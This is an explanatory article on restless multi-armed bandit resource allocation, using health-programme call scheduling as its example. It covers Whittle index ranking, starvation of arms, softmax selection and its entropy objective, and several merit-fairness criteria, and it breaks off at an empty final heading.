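# Softmax Selection and Fairness in Multi-Armed Bandit Resource Allocation

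## What is a bandit allocation problem, and why are some arms never chosen?

A bandit allocation problem is a repeated decision about who or what gets a scarce resource. For example, a health worker might look after 100 tuberculosis patients and have time to phone ten of them each week to encourage them to keep taking their medicine. Each week she has to choose again, with some patients doing better and some worse than before. The name comes from slot machines, which are called "one-armed bandits". A player in front of a row of them has to decide which arm to pull next.

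An *arm* is one candidate for the resource, here a patient, and a *round* is one occasion for choosing, here a week. The *budget* k is the number of arms the worker can select in a round, here 10 out of n = 100. The *reward* is whatever she wants more of, such as one point for every patient who takes the medicine that week. A *policy* is a rule that uses what she knows to choose the ten patients.

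In the classic version of the problem, the player can learn each arm's average reward only by pulling it. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 for two medical treatments, hoping to reduce the number of patients who got the worse one. Pulling an arm that looks poor sacrifices expected reward now but may correct a mistaken belief. Researchers usually measure performance by *regret*, the shortfall against someone who knew the best arm from the start. If μ* is the best arm's average reward, the average regret over T rounds is μ* minus the mean of the expected rewards in those rounds. Suppose one drug cures 60% of patients and another 40%. A doctor who keeps alternating between them cures half the patients on average, so the average regret stays at 0.10, while a good learning rule would bring it down towards zero.

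### Arms that change on their own

In the classic problem, an arm that nobody pulls stays as it was. But a patient who gets no call this week may still stop taking her pills, or start again unprompted. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle introduced the *restless bandit*, which drops the assumption that arms stay the same unless pulled. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) surveys the large literature on this problem.

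The best-documented use is a call programme for mothers in India, described by Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) in *Decisions and Deployment*. The non-profit ARMMAN sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and a restless-bandit system picked which of them would also get a live call. Each mother is an arm with two states, engaged and not engaged. She counts as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.

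The tuberculosis patients can be modelled the same way, with "adhering" and "lapsed" as the two states. Four probabilities then describe a patient completely. For example, if an invented patient, Asha, has lapsed, her chance of adhering next week is 0.2 without a call and 0.5 with one. If she is adhering, her chance of still adhering next week is 0.7 without a call and 0.9 with one.

What is a call to Asha worth? Part of the answer is next week's reward, but an adhering patient is also likelier to adhere the week after, so the calculation has to look further ahead. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later weeks count. With γ = 0.8, an adhering week counts as 1 if it comes next, 0.8 if it comes a week later, 0.64 a week after that, and so on. The *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward to expect from a patient now in state s. Q(s, a) is the same total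 when the worker's action this week, a, is fixed. Writing p for the chance that the patient adheres next week, given her state and the action,

Q(s, a) = p + γ [p · V(adhering) + (1 − p) · V(lapsed)].

V depends on what the worker will do in later weeks. The simplest assumption is that she never calls Asha again, and then V(lapsed) = 1.67 and V(adhering) = 2.50. Calling a lapsed Asha this week gives Q = 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 × 2.50) + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.67 = 2.17, while passing her over gives 1.67. The difference, 0.50, is the *selection advantage* λ: an arm's Q-value if selected now minus its Q-value if passed over. When Asha is adhering, λ is 0.33. A little algebra shows where these numbers come from:

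λ = (rise in the chance of adhering) × (1 + γ [V(adhering) − V(lapsed)]).

The first factor is how much a call changes the patient's chance of adhering. The second is the value of a week of adherence, including its effect on later weeks. The formula has no term for how badly off the patient is or how long she has waited.

### Ranking by index

With one patient, the worker should call, because a call helps. With 100 patients and ten calls, whether to call Asha depends on the state of everyone else, now and later. There are 2^100 possible combinations of states, about 10^30, and in each there are some 17 trillion ways to pick ten people. *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) proved that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited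 time. A fast method that always finds the best choices is therefore unlikely to exist. Computer scientists regard PSPACE-hardness as stronger evidence of intractability than the more familiar NP-hardness. The result holds even when chance plays no part in how the arms change state.

So planners use a shortcut, usually Whittle's. Suppose the worker earns a bonus of m reward points for each week she doesn't call Asha. Calling is better if there is no bonus, and not calling is better if the bonus is huge. The *Whittle index* of Asha's current state is the smallest bonus at which the two are equally good. (Many authors call this bonus λ, but here λ is the selection advantage.) For a lapsed Asha the index is 0.50, the same as λ above, because with that bonus the worker loses nothing by never calling her, which is the future we assumed in calculating V. For an adhering Asha it is 0.29, a bit below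 her λ of 0.33, because with such a small bonus the worker would still call her after any lapse, so a lapse does less damage.

The index makes sense only if the arm is *indexable*: as the bonus rises, the set of states in which resting the arm is best must grow from none to all without losing any along the way. Otherwise a state could switch from "rest" back to "call" at a higher bonus, and no single number would describe that state. Researchers have to prove indexability separately for each model, which is often difficult. With a fixed end date, the index can also change over time. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that in their two-state model the index falls as the last round approaches. In the final week it equals the amount by which a call raises the chance of adhering, which is 0.3 for a lapsed Asha.

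Once every patient has an index, the policy is to sort the list and call the top k. Sorting is fast, and each index depends on only one patient. The policy is justified by a relaxation in which Whittle replaced "exactly k arms every round" with "k arms on average". Under this looser limit, the problem splits into separate one-arm problems, where a call is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the bonus, which is the same for every patient. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that as n and k grow in fixed proportion, the best reward per arm under the strict limit approaches the best under the loose one. Whittle conjectured that the reward per arm from his ranking would also approach the optimum, and later proofs confirmed this under technical conditions.

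*Indexability* is a property of the arms that doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, so the ranking can still be suboptimal in any finite case. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) reports that another planning method beat the Whittle rule by about 200 points of average reward on data from the ARMMAN programme, with 1,000 calls a week.

Still, ranking has a measurable benefit. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, followed 23,003 mothers for seven weeks in three groups. One group got no extra calls. In another, staff called about 225 mothers a week in order of Whittle index, and in the third they made the same number of calls by going down the list in turn. Compared with no extra calls, the index group had 32% fewer drops in engagement (p = 0.044). The group called in turn had 5% fewer, which was not statistically distinguishable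 from no effect. The index group also had 28% fewer drops than the group called in turn, but with a p-value of 0.098 that result is only suggestive. Even so, anyone who objects to ranking has to consider that equal turns may do almost no good when calls are this scarce.

### How an arm drops out of the ranking

Here is Asha with two more invented patients, Bina and Chitra, again with γ = 0.8.

| | Asha | Bina | Chitra |
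|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed: chance of adhering next week, without / with a call | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.05 / 0.1 |
| Adhering: chance of adhering next week, without / with a call | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.95 |
| Whittle index when lapsed | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Whittle index when adhering | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Suppose the worker can call either Asha or Bina each week, but not both. Asha's lowest index, 0.29, is above Bina's highest, 0.17, so Asha gets the call every week. This is *starvation*, where an arm is never or almost never selected over the whole period. Weekly calls would double the share of weeks in which Bina adheres, from 20% to 40%. But they would raise Asha's share from 40% to 83%, and the ranking compares only the gains. The time Bina has waited does not affect her index, which depends only on her state.

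The outcome can be just as lopsided even when the gap between two patients is small. If Bina's index were 0.28 in both states, she would still get nothing. When patients are ranked by index, any lasting difference between two of them, however slight, can give one everything and the other nothing.

Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, ran 1,000 simulations, each with two randomly generated arms and one pull per round for 365 rounds. In 515 of the runs, the two arms' indices never overlapped, and one arm received every pull. In most of the others, the arms shared the pulls about equally. The planner saw an arm's state only when pulling it, so an arm's index could drift while it waited, which should have given the neglected arm a better chance of being pulled. The pattern persists with more arms; in a simulation by Li and Varakantham with 100 arms, nearly half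 were never pulled.

Chitra can be passed over for a different reason. While she is adhering, her index of 0.63 is the highest in the table, because a call is very effective at keeping her on track. Now suppose that in one busy week ten other patients rank higher and she gets no call. She then has a 40% chance of lapsing. If she lapses, a call raises her chance of recovery only from 5% to 10%, so her index drops to 0.16, the lowest in the table. She stays there until she recovers unaided, which at 5% a week takes 20 weeks on average. Li and Varakantham describe this loop in public health programmes, where a patient without support slides into a state in which support achieves little, and the low expected gain then keeps her off the list. Each week's ranking is correct given Chitra's state that week, but her state is partly the result of earlier rankings.

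Starvation can also affect whole groups. No programme has enough history on one mother to estimate her four probabilities, so Mate and colleagues sorted mothers into 40 clusters, using enrolment details such as age, education and income bracket, and gave everyone in a cluster the same probabilities. With two states per cluster, there are 80 possible index values for the entire population. If both of a cluster's values rank low, everyone in it waits, and who is in it depends on details such as education and income. In the first weeks of the trial, the index group's calls went to only a handful of the 80 combinations of cluster and state, while taking turns spread the calls widely. ARMMAN's rule against calling the same mother again within a set number of weeks worked against this concentration by forcing calls to move down the list.

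### Whom the arms stand for

In the call programme the arms are women, and an arm that gets nothing is a woman who gets no call. In other work, it is often a mistake to read a result about fairness between arms as a result about fairness between people.

In a clinical trial, the arms are the treatments and each round is a patient. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* that most work on fair bandits protects the arms, whereas a trial needs to protect the patients, who are the rounds. Giving every drug an equal share of the patients would be fair to the drugs but bad for everyone who got a poor one. Minimizing average regret can also be unfair to patients. Suppose the best drug cures 80% of patients, and a doctor gives the first 100 of 1,000 patients a drug that cures 10% and the other 900 the best one. The average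 regret is 0.07. If all 1,000 had received a drug that cures 70%, it would have been 0.10, so the first trial scores better even though its first 100 patients had a much lower chance of being cured. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025) also note in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* that average regret can be low despite large disparities between users.

Never choosing an arm wrongs someone only if the arm is a person or reliably represents one, which is not true of every problem. *Learning to Call* (2025) concerns another Indian programme of health messages, Kilkari, where the arms are times of day and the aim is to learn when a particular mother answers the phone. A time slot has no claim to be chosen. In *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, Sharma and Meshram (2026) model a charging station for electric cars. Each arm is a position in the queue,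 and when one car leaves, another takes its place. Equal service for every position would guarantee little for any driver, so they measure fairness between classes of user instead.

When the arms are people, fairness can be judged *ex ante*, by their chances before the draw, or *ex post*, by what each person received after it. If the worker with ten calls a week and 100 patients draws ten names from a hat each week, the allocation is equal ex ante because every patient has a 10% chance. Yet after ten weeks about 35 of the 100 will have had no call (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35), while others will have had two or three. If she had gone down the list in turn, all 100 would have had exactly one. Under the Whittle ranking, Bina fares badly by both standards because she has no chance of being called and so never receives a call.

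Sometimes no policy can make allocations equal ex post. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) reports that the ARMMAN programme has 200,000 mothers enrolled at any one time and staff for 1,000 live calls a week, with at most one call per mother. Calling everyone on the list once would take 200 weeks. The messages run from pregnancy until a year after the birth, which is less than half that long, so more than half of the mothers will never get a live call under any policy. The policy still determines whether each mother has a chance of a call, and how large that chance is.

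## What does a softmax rule do, and what does it maximise?

A softmax rule replaces the ranking with a weighted lottery, in which every arm has some chance and arms with higher values have better chances. If a planner can select one of n arms, and their values are v₁ to vₙ, then arm i's chance is

pᵢ = exp(c·vᵢ) / [exp(c·v₁) + … + exp(c·vₙ)],

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and e is about 2.718. Dividing by the sum makes the chances add up to 1. The *inverse temperature* c, which is zero or larger, sets how closely the chances follow the values. The values can be whatever the planner would otherwise rank by, such as Whittle indices or selection advantages. (Selecting k arms at once takes an extra step.)

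Suppose a health worker can make one call, and four patients are waiting: Devi (value 2), Esha and Farah (value 1 each), and Gita (value 0). At c = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1.00. They add up to 13.83, so Devi's chance of getting the call is 7.39/13.83 = 0.534. The last column of the table shows each patient's value multiplied by her chance, and these products add up to the expected value of the call.

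| c | Devi (2) | Esha and Farah (1), each | Gita (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.072 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.00004 | 1.99 |

At c = 0 the call goes to a random patient. As c grows, Devi's chance of getting the call approaches 1, so the lottery turns back into a ranking. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) likewise treats softmax selection as a path between uniform sampling and always taking the arm that looks best.

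The worker can also run the same lottery by multiplying each value by c, adding to each a fresh random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and calling whoever has the highest total. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) uses this method in its analysis. This is the old ranking with some luck added. On the scale of the values, the luck has a standard deviation of about 1.28/c, which is more than the gap between Devi and Esha at c = 1 and about a quarter of the gap at c = 5.

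The formula came from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of finding a system in a state of a given energy, and high temperatures make the states more equally likely. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, trace the function to Luce, who studied human choice, and the name, a blend of "soft" and "argmax", to Bridle. Softmax selection became a standard way to explore in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a program experimenting purely at random is as likely to try a hopeless option as a promising one, whereas softmax favours the promising ones. The aim was to find good actions, without regard to fairness among them.

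Papers differ in what they mean by τ. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026) uses it for the inverse temperature, while *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the temperature, 1/c. A large τ therefore means close to a ranking in the first paper and close to a random draw in the second.

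### The odds between two arms

If you divide one arm's chance by another's, the sum in the denominator cancels:

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(c × (vᵢ − vⱼ)).

So at c = 1, Devi is 2.72 times as likely as Esha to get the call, and 7.39 times as likely as Gita. With only two arms, the better arm's chance of being chosen is 1/(1 + exp(−c × gap)), which is the logistic curve.

Under softmax, the odds between two patients don't depend on who else is on the list. Decision theorists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Many simple rules lack it, including *ε-greedy*, which picks the best arm most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks at random from all of them. ε-greedy gives Esha and Gita equal chances while Devi is on the list. If Devi and Farah leave the programme, Esha becomes the best arm and gets nearly every call. Under softmax, Esha is 2.72 times as likely as Gita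 to get a call both before and after they leave.

Pitis (2026) proves in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that, with three or more arms, softmax is the only rule whose odds depend only on the value gap and always favour the better arm. Devi's odds against Gita must equal her odds against Esha times Esha's odds against Gita. The odds for a gap of 2 must therefore be the square of the odds for a gap of 1 and, in general, adding gaps must multiply their odds. Among increasing functions, only exponentials turn sums into products.

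Pitis thinks independence of irrelevant alternatives is not always desirable, and gives the example of ten rewordings of one answer and one different answer, all equally good. Softmax gives the ten rewordings a combined 91% chance of being chosen. This is not a problem if the arms are patients, since ten similar patients are still ten people. But if the arms are treatments, a drug listed at ten different doses would get ten times the chance of an equally good rival. The usual remedy is to draw the drug first and then the dose.

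### Why c means nothing without a scale

The chances depend only on the differences between the values, because adding the same number to every value multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor. Values of 12, 11, 11 and 10 produce exactly the chances in the table above. Gita's chance is therefore the same whether a call would do her no good or nearly as much good as it would do Devi.

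Multiplying every value by a constant does change the chances, just as multiplying c by that constant would. With values of 20, 10, 10 and 0, c = 1 has the same effect as c = 10 had before. In the earlier example, Asha and Bina have Whittle indices of 0.29 and 0.17, a gap of 0.12. At c = 2, the odds in Asha's favour are exp(0.24) = 1.27 to one, so she gets 56% of the calls and Bina gets 44%. If the programme starts scoring a week of adherence as 100 points instead of 1 but leaves c at 2, the gap becomes 12 and the odds rise to about 26 billion to one, although nothing about either woman has changed. As Pitis points out, claims about the "right" temperature are meaningless until the reward scale is set.

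Once the scale is fixed, c limits how much a small difference between arms' values can affect their chances. With an index of 0.28, just below Asha's, Bina would get 49.5% of the calls at c = 2, but none under the ranking. Two arms' chances never differ by more than c/2 times the gap between their values, a result that Gao and Pavel report for c = 1. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) derives a related limit, also proportional to c, on how far the chances can move when the values themselves change. So an estimation error of a given size distorts the chances less when c is low.

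### The price of spreading the chances

*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) describes a basic tension between taking the action with the highest expected value and avoiding "starving" the others. The four-patient table shows this trade-off. Raising c from 0 to 1 adds 0.46 to the expected value, raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.30, and raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 0.23. Expected value never falls as c rises, because its rate of increase equals the variance of the value under the current lottery, and a variance can't be negative.

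Gita's chance, by contrast, falls by a factor of about 3.5 in the first step, about 5 in the second, and more than 300 in the third. At c = 5, with one call a week, she would wait over 400 years on average. A softmax rule gives every arm a chance above zero but doesn't guarantee how large that chance is, so at high c an arm may still almost never be chosen.

To say what the rule maximises, we need a measure of how evenly a lottery spreads its chances. The standard one is *entropy*:

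H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ).

Entropy, H, is 0 when one arm is certain to be chosen and is highest, at ln(n), when all n arms have equal chances. Its exponential, exp(H), is more intuitive and is called the *effective number of arms*. If m arms have equal chances and the rest have none, H is ln(m) and the effective number is m. For the four patients, the effective number is 4 at c = 0, 3.20 at c = 1, 2.08 at c = 2 and 1.08 at c = 5. At c = 2, the calls are about as concentrated as if the worker were drawing between two patients with equal chances.

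The effective number is a kind of average, so it can hide the fact that someone has been left out. If 99 of 100 patients share the chances equally and the last has none, the effective number is 99, close to the maximum of 100.

### What softmax maximises

Out of all possible lotteries over the arms, the softmax lottery has the highest total of

expected value + entropy/c.

The planner would give up 1/c points of expected value for one more unit of entropy. This is half a point at c = 2, and it falls towards zero as c grows.

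The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the softmax chances, and write Z for the sum in the denominator of the formula. Taking logarithms gives vᵢ = (ln pᵢ + ln Z)/c. Now take any lottery q over the same arms, and substitute this expression for the values:

expected value of q + H(q)/c = (ln Z)/c − KL(q, p)/c,

where KL(q, p) is the sum of qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over all the arms. This sum, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative: ln(x) is at most x − 1, so −KL(q, p) is at most the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero because both lotteries add up to 1. It equals zero only if q and p are the same. Since ln Z doesn't depend on q, the best choice of q is p. Nachum and colleagues use the same argument for decisions in sequence, with entropy added up over time.

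Softmax gives even Gita some chance of a call, though a call to her is worth the least. Suppose she had no chance, and the worker moved a small chance, δ, from Devi to her. That would lower expected value by 2δ but raise entropy by roughly δ ln(1/δ). Because ln(1/δ) grows without limit as δ shrinks, a small enough shift is always worthwhile. At c = 5, shifting more stops being worthwhile once Gita's chance reaches about exp(−10), or 0.00005.

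The maximum is (ln Z)/c, the *log-sum-exp* of the values. At c = 1 it is 2.63, higher than any of the four patients' values, because it includes the entropy bonus. Gao and Pavel warn that some optimisation papers also call this quantity "softmax". It differs from the lottery's expected reward, which is 1.46.

It also follows that no lottery with the same expected value has more entropy than softmax. But the lottery with the most entropy isn't necessarily the best one for whoever has the smallest chance. An ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.54 would also have an expected value of 1.46 here, with an effective number of 3.06 instead of 3.20. It would give Gita a chance of 0.134 instead of 0.072, because ε-greedy doesn't distinguish between her and the two patients in the middle.

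The derivation does not explain why anyone should value entropy. Nachum and colleagues add it because it encourages exploration and helps stop a learning program from settling too early on a poor policy. Pitis interprets it as the value to an agent of keeping its options open. Neither is a benefit to the patients in the lottery, so a planner who uses softmax for fairness needs a separate argument that spreading the chances is worth 1/c per unit of entropy.

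### How much one choice can cost

The same result puts a limit on the loss. Always calling Devi is also a lottery, one with an entropy of 0, and its total is simply 2. The softmax total can't be lower than that, so

2 ≤ expected value + entropy/c.

The expected loss compared with calling the best patient is therefore at most entropy/c. Entropy is at most ln(n), so the loss is at most ln(n)/c, whatever the values are.

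| c | Actual loss | Entropy/c | ln(4)/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.28 |

The simpler limit, ln(n)/c, is useful because a planner can calculate it before knowing any of the values, and because it grows slowly with the number of arms. Increasing the number of arms from 100 to 200,000 raises it only from 4.6/c to 12.2/c. The limit applies to one choice, and losses add up over many rounds.

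But the limit is often much larger than the actual loss. For fixed values, the loss eventually shrinks exponentially as c rises, much faster than 1/c. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, prove a corresponding exponential rate for planning over many rounds. The limit is looser because it must hold for every possible set of values, including those that give the largest loss for the chosen c. Wrong choices lose little when the gap is very small and are rare when it is very large, so the worst case lies in between. With four arms, it occurs when one arm beats three equal ones by about 1.6/c, and the loss is then 0.60/c, less than half the limit of ln(4)/c.

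This matters when someone has to pick c. Suppose the worker is willing to lose 0.1 per call on average. Using the general limit, ln(4)/c, she would set c to 13.9, and Gita's chance would be about one in a trillion. With these four patients, c = 2.9 is enough to keep the loss to about 0.1, and it leaves Gita a chance of about one in 400. A planner who relies on the general limit to protect the reward can starve an arm unnecessarily. Where the actual values are known, it's better to calculate the loss from them.

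### What softmax cannot do

For any c above zero, a higher value means a better chance. Gita may be lucky in a particular draw, but no setting of c gives her a better chance than Devi. At c = 0, their chances are equal.

Waiting doesn't improve her chance either. If her value and the others' stay the same, she has the same chance in week 100 as in week 1, even if she has never had a call. Chitra would still lose priority when she lapses, because her Whittle index falls from 0.63 to 0.16. At c = 5, that fall divides her odds by about ten relative to any patient whose index hasn't changed. Her chance of a call would be much smaller than before, but a strict ranking might give her none.

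A planner could add points to the values for need or waiting time, and Gita might then overtake Devi. But the values would no longer measure expected reward alone, and ln(n)/c would limit the loss in adjusted score rather than in weeks of adherence.

Pitis says a minimal condition of rationality is that better actions get higher probability. This is hard to dispute when an agent is choosing among its own options, but when a health worker is choosing which patients to call, it amounts to a moral judgement that patients who would gain more from a call should have a better chance of getting one.

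## When is it fair to favour the better arm?

*Merit fairness* is the idea that an arm's chance of being chosen should follow its value. For example, patients who would gain more from a call should have a better chance of getting one. The idea has several precise versions, which differ in how closely the chances must follow value.

### A worse arm may not have the better chance

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, start from people applying for loans or college places. They hold that it is unfair to prefer one applicant to another who is at least as well qualified. If pᵢ is arm i's chance and vᵢ its expected reward, then for every pair of arms in every round,

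pᵢ > pⱼ only if vᵢ > vⱼ.

Two applicants with equal values must therefore have equal chances. The rule compares individuals, so a lender could still give fewer loans to a population that repays less often. But the lender may not favour someone over a member of that population unless that person is more creditworthy.

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) extends the rule to choices that affect the future by replacing the immediate reward with the long-run value Q. A rule based only on immediate reward would forbid giving up some reward now for more later. This matters in the earlier example. When both patients have lapsed, a call raises Bina's chance of adhering next week twice as much as it raises Chitra's. But their Whittle indices are almost the same, because calls work so well on Chitra once she is adhering.

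Uniform selection satisfies this rule because it gives every arm the same chance. Greedy selection, which always takes the arm with the highest value, also satisfies it if ties are split evenly. Jabbari and colleagues call the rule "weakly meritocratic" and regard it as necessary for fairness but not sufficient, because a firm could satisfy it by choosing group A's candidate whenever she is better and tossing a coin whenever group B's candidate is better.

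Li and Varakantham use a formula that looks nearly identical:

pᵢ ≥ pⱼ only if vᵢ ≥ vⱼ.

Now an arm with a higher value must have a strictly better chance. Uniform selection fails unless all the values are equal. Greedy selection fails whenever two arms below the top have different values. In the four-patient example, it gives neither Esha (value 1) nor Gita (value 0) any chance, although a call would do Esha more good. Softmax passes at any finite c above zero, because exp(c·v) rises with v.

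Li and Varakantham define a fair policy in words as one that never prefers an action to another with a higher long-run reward. Uniform selection fits this definition, but their formula excludes it. The formula still allows two equally valuable arms to have different selection probabilities. A version in their appendix prevents this by using "if and only if", and softmax satisfies that version too.

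### Why order does not prevent starvation

Li and Varakantham present their constraint as a way to avoid starvation, but it can't do this by itself. Suppose arm j's value is always at least g below arm i's. Under softmax,

pⱼ = pᵢ × exp(−c(vᵢ − vⱼ)) ≤ exp(−cg).

Over T rounds, the chance that arm j is ever selected is at most T × exp(−cg). The planner can push this chance below any small number ε by setting c above ln(T/ε)/g, and the rule still satisfies every version of the order criterion.

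Greedy selection gives Gita no calls and fails the stricter test, but a softmax rule can pass it while giving her almost no chance of a call. Her value is 2 below Devi's, so with c = 5.5 and one call a week for ten years (520 calls), she has less than a 1% chance of ever getting one. The same is true of Bina, whose index is at least 0.12 below Asha's in every state, although c then has to be about 91.

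By Li and Varakantham's definition, softmax is exactly as fair at c = 50 as at c = 0.5, although they say that c controls a trade-off between fairness and reward, with a small c favouring fairness. Changing c changes how evenly the rule spreads the calls, which the definition doesn't measure. The definition restricts who can have a higher chance of a call, but not how much higher. It would also allow a 25.01% chance for Devi and 24.99% for Gita, even though Devi would gain far more from a call.

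### Choosing an arm as often as it is best

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, make both complaints about the order rule of Joseph and colleagues. It lets a slightly better group win every time, and it allows a random choice even when one group is much better. They propose *calibrated fairness*:

pᵢ = the probability that arm i's reward turns out to be the highest,

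with a random draw to settle ties. In their hiring example, the arms are groups and each selection is one candidate. A group with a lower average may still contain many of the best candidates.

Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Their average rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, so greedy selection always chooses the steady arm. Calibrated selection chooses the steady arm 60% of the time and the risky arm 40%.

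Calibration can contradict the order rule. If the risky arm gave a reward of 1.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, its average would be 0.9, below the other arm's 1.0. But it would give the higher reward 60% of the time, so calibration would select it more often despite its lower average.

Calibration can also reduce the number of patients cured. Take the two drugs from the first section, which cure 60% and 40% of patients. If the outcomes are independent, the better drug does better 60% of the time, counting half the ties as wins, so calibration gives it to 60% of patients. Overall, 52% are cured, hardly more than the 50% cured if the doctor had alternated. The rate is this low because nobody knows in advance which patients would do better on the weaker drug, so the 40% who receive it are chosen at random.

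Nor does calibration rule out starvation. If rewards don't vary, the best arm is best every time, and calibration becomes greedy selection.

Softmax is calibrated if each arm's actual reward is its value plus independent Gumbel noise of scale 1/c. It then selects each arm as often as that arm would turn out best, by the Gumbel method described earlier. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) covers this method in detail. Liu and colleagues discuss an equivalent case, the Plackett–Luce model, in which an arm's chance of being best is its quality divided by the total quality of all arms. Setting quality to exp(c·v), where v is the arm's value, gives softmax.

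With other kinds of reward, there may be no single c that works for every pair of arms. Softmax is calibrated at c = 2.03 for the drugs that cure 60% and 40% of patients, but it would need c = 2.75 for a pair that cure 90% and 10%.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to the planner's uncertainty about merit. They consider it highly unfair to always rank a job applicant with a 3.9 grade average above one with a 3.8, because the difference is only weak evidence that the first is better. Under their rule, someone with probability q of truly being among the best k must have at least a φ × q chance of a place in the top k, where a policymaker sets φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a patient who has a 20% chance of belonging in the top ten would get at least a 10% chance of one of the ten calls.

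As the evidence improves, this rule allows an increasingly strict ranking, so it protects a patient only while there is real doubt about her place in that ranking. The rule also uses only the order of the merits, so doubling every value has no effect, whereas under softmax it would change the selection probabilities.

### Chances in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, worry about winner-takes-all outcomes. A website that promotes albums will soon learn which one gets the most clicks and keep showing it, even if others are almost as good. Their remedy is to make each arm's chance proportional to its merit:

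pᵢ = f(vᵢ) / [f(v₁) + … + f(vₙ)].

The *merit function* f turns an arm's value into a positive number, and the planner chooses it. If f(x) = exp(cx), selecting arms in proportion to their merit gives exactly the softmax formula. Wang and colleagues use this function in their experiments because varying c makes it easy to compare steeper and flatter merit functions.

The choice of c therefore determines how much merit counts. Each extra point of value multiplies an arm's chance, relative to the others, by exp(c). At c = 0.69, one extra point doubles it, so Devi, Esha, Farah and Gita have chances in the ratio 4:2:2:1, or 44%, 22%, 22% and 11%. A planner could first decide how many times greater a patient's chance should be, relative to the others, if a call would bring her one more week of adherence. If that number is r, then c = ln(r).

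The exponential is only one possible merit function. With f(x) = x, a patient who would gain 0.2 from a call has twice the chance of one who would gain 0.1. Under the exponential with c = 0.69, her chance is only 7% higher, the same advantage that a patient with a value of 2.0 has over one with 1.9. Changing the unit of reward changes the chances under the exponential but not under the linear function. However, the linear function would give Gita no chance of a call, because her value is zero. The planner can't use the criterion to decide which function is right.

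In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, with 14 arms and c = 4, standard learning algorithms were giving virtually all the exposure to one arm after two million rounds, although another arm was only slightly worse. The algorithms designed for proportional exposure converged to the fair shares. In other experiments, the researchers set c to 10, which makes an arm whose reward is always 1 about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reward is always 0. A steep merit function can therefore also leave an arm with almost no exposure.

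Selecting several arms at once can also make proportional shares impossible. Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026), in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, multiply each proportional share by the budget k, which works only if no arm has more than 1/k of the total merit. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) notes the same obstacle. With two calls for our four patients at c = 1, Devi's chance would have to be 2 × 0.534, or 107%. The worker could draw two names one at a time instead, but the chances would no longer be proportional to merit.

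Sharma and colleagues also need a different measure of merit, because in their problem the planner sees only the total reward of the selected set. They use a version of the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an arm's contribution over the sets it could join.

The table compares the criteria.

| Criterion | Uniform | Greedy, splitting ties | Softmax, finite c > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better chance requires a higher value | Passes | Passes | Passes |
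| A higher value requires a better chance | Fails unless all values are equal | Fails if values below the top differ | Passes |
| Calibration | Passes if all arms are equally likely to be best | Passes if the top arm is always best | Passes if rewards have Gumbel noise of scale 1/c |
| Proportional exposure | Passes if f is constant | Fails for any positive f | Passes if f(x) = exp(cx) |

### Is reward a good measure of merit?

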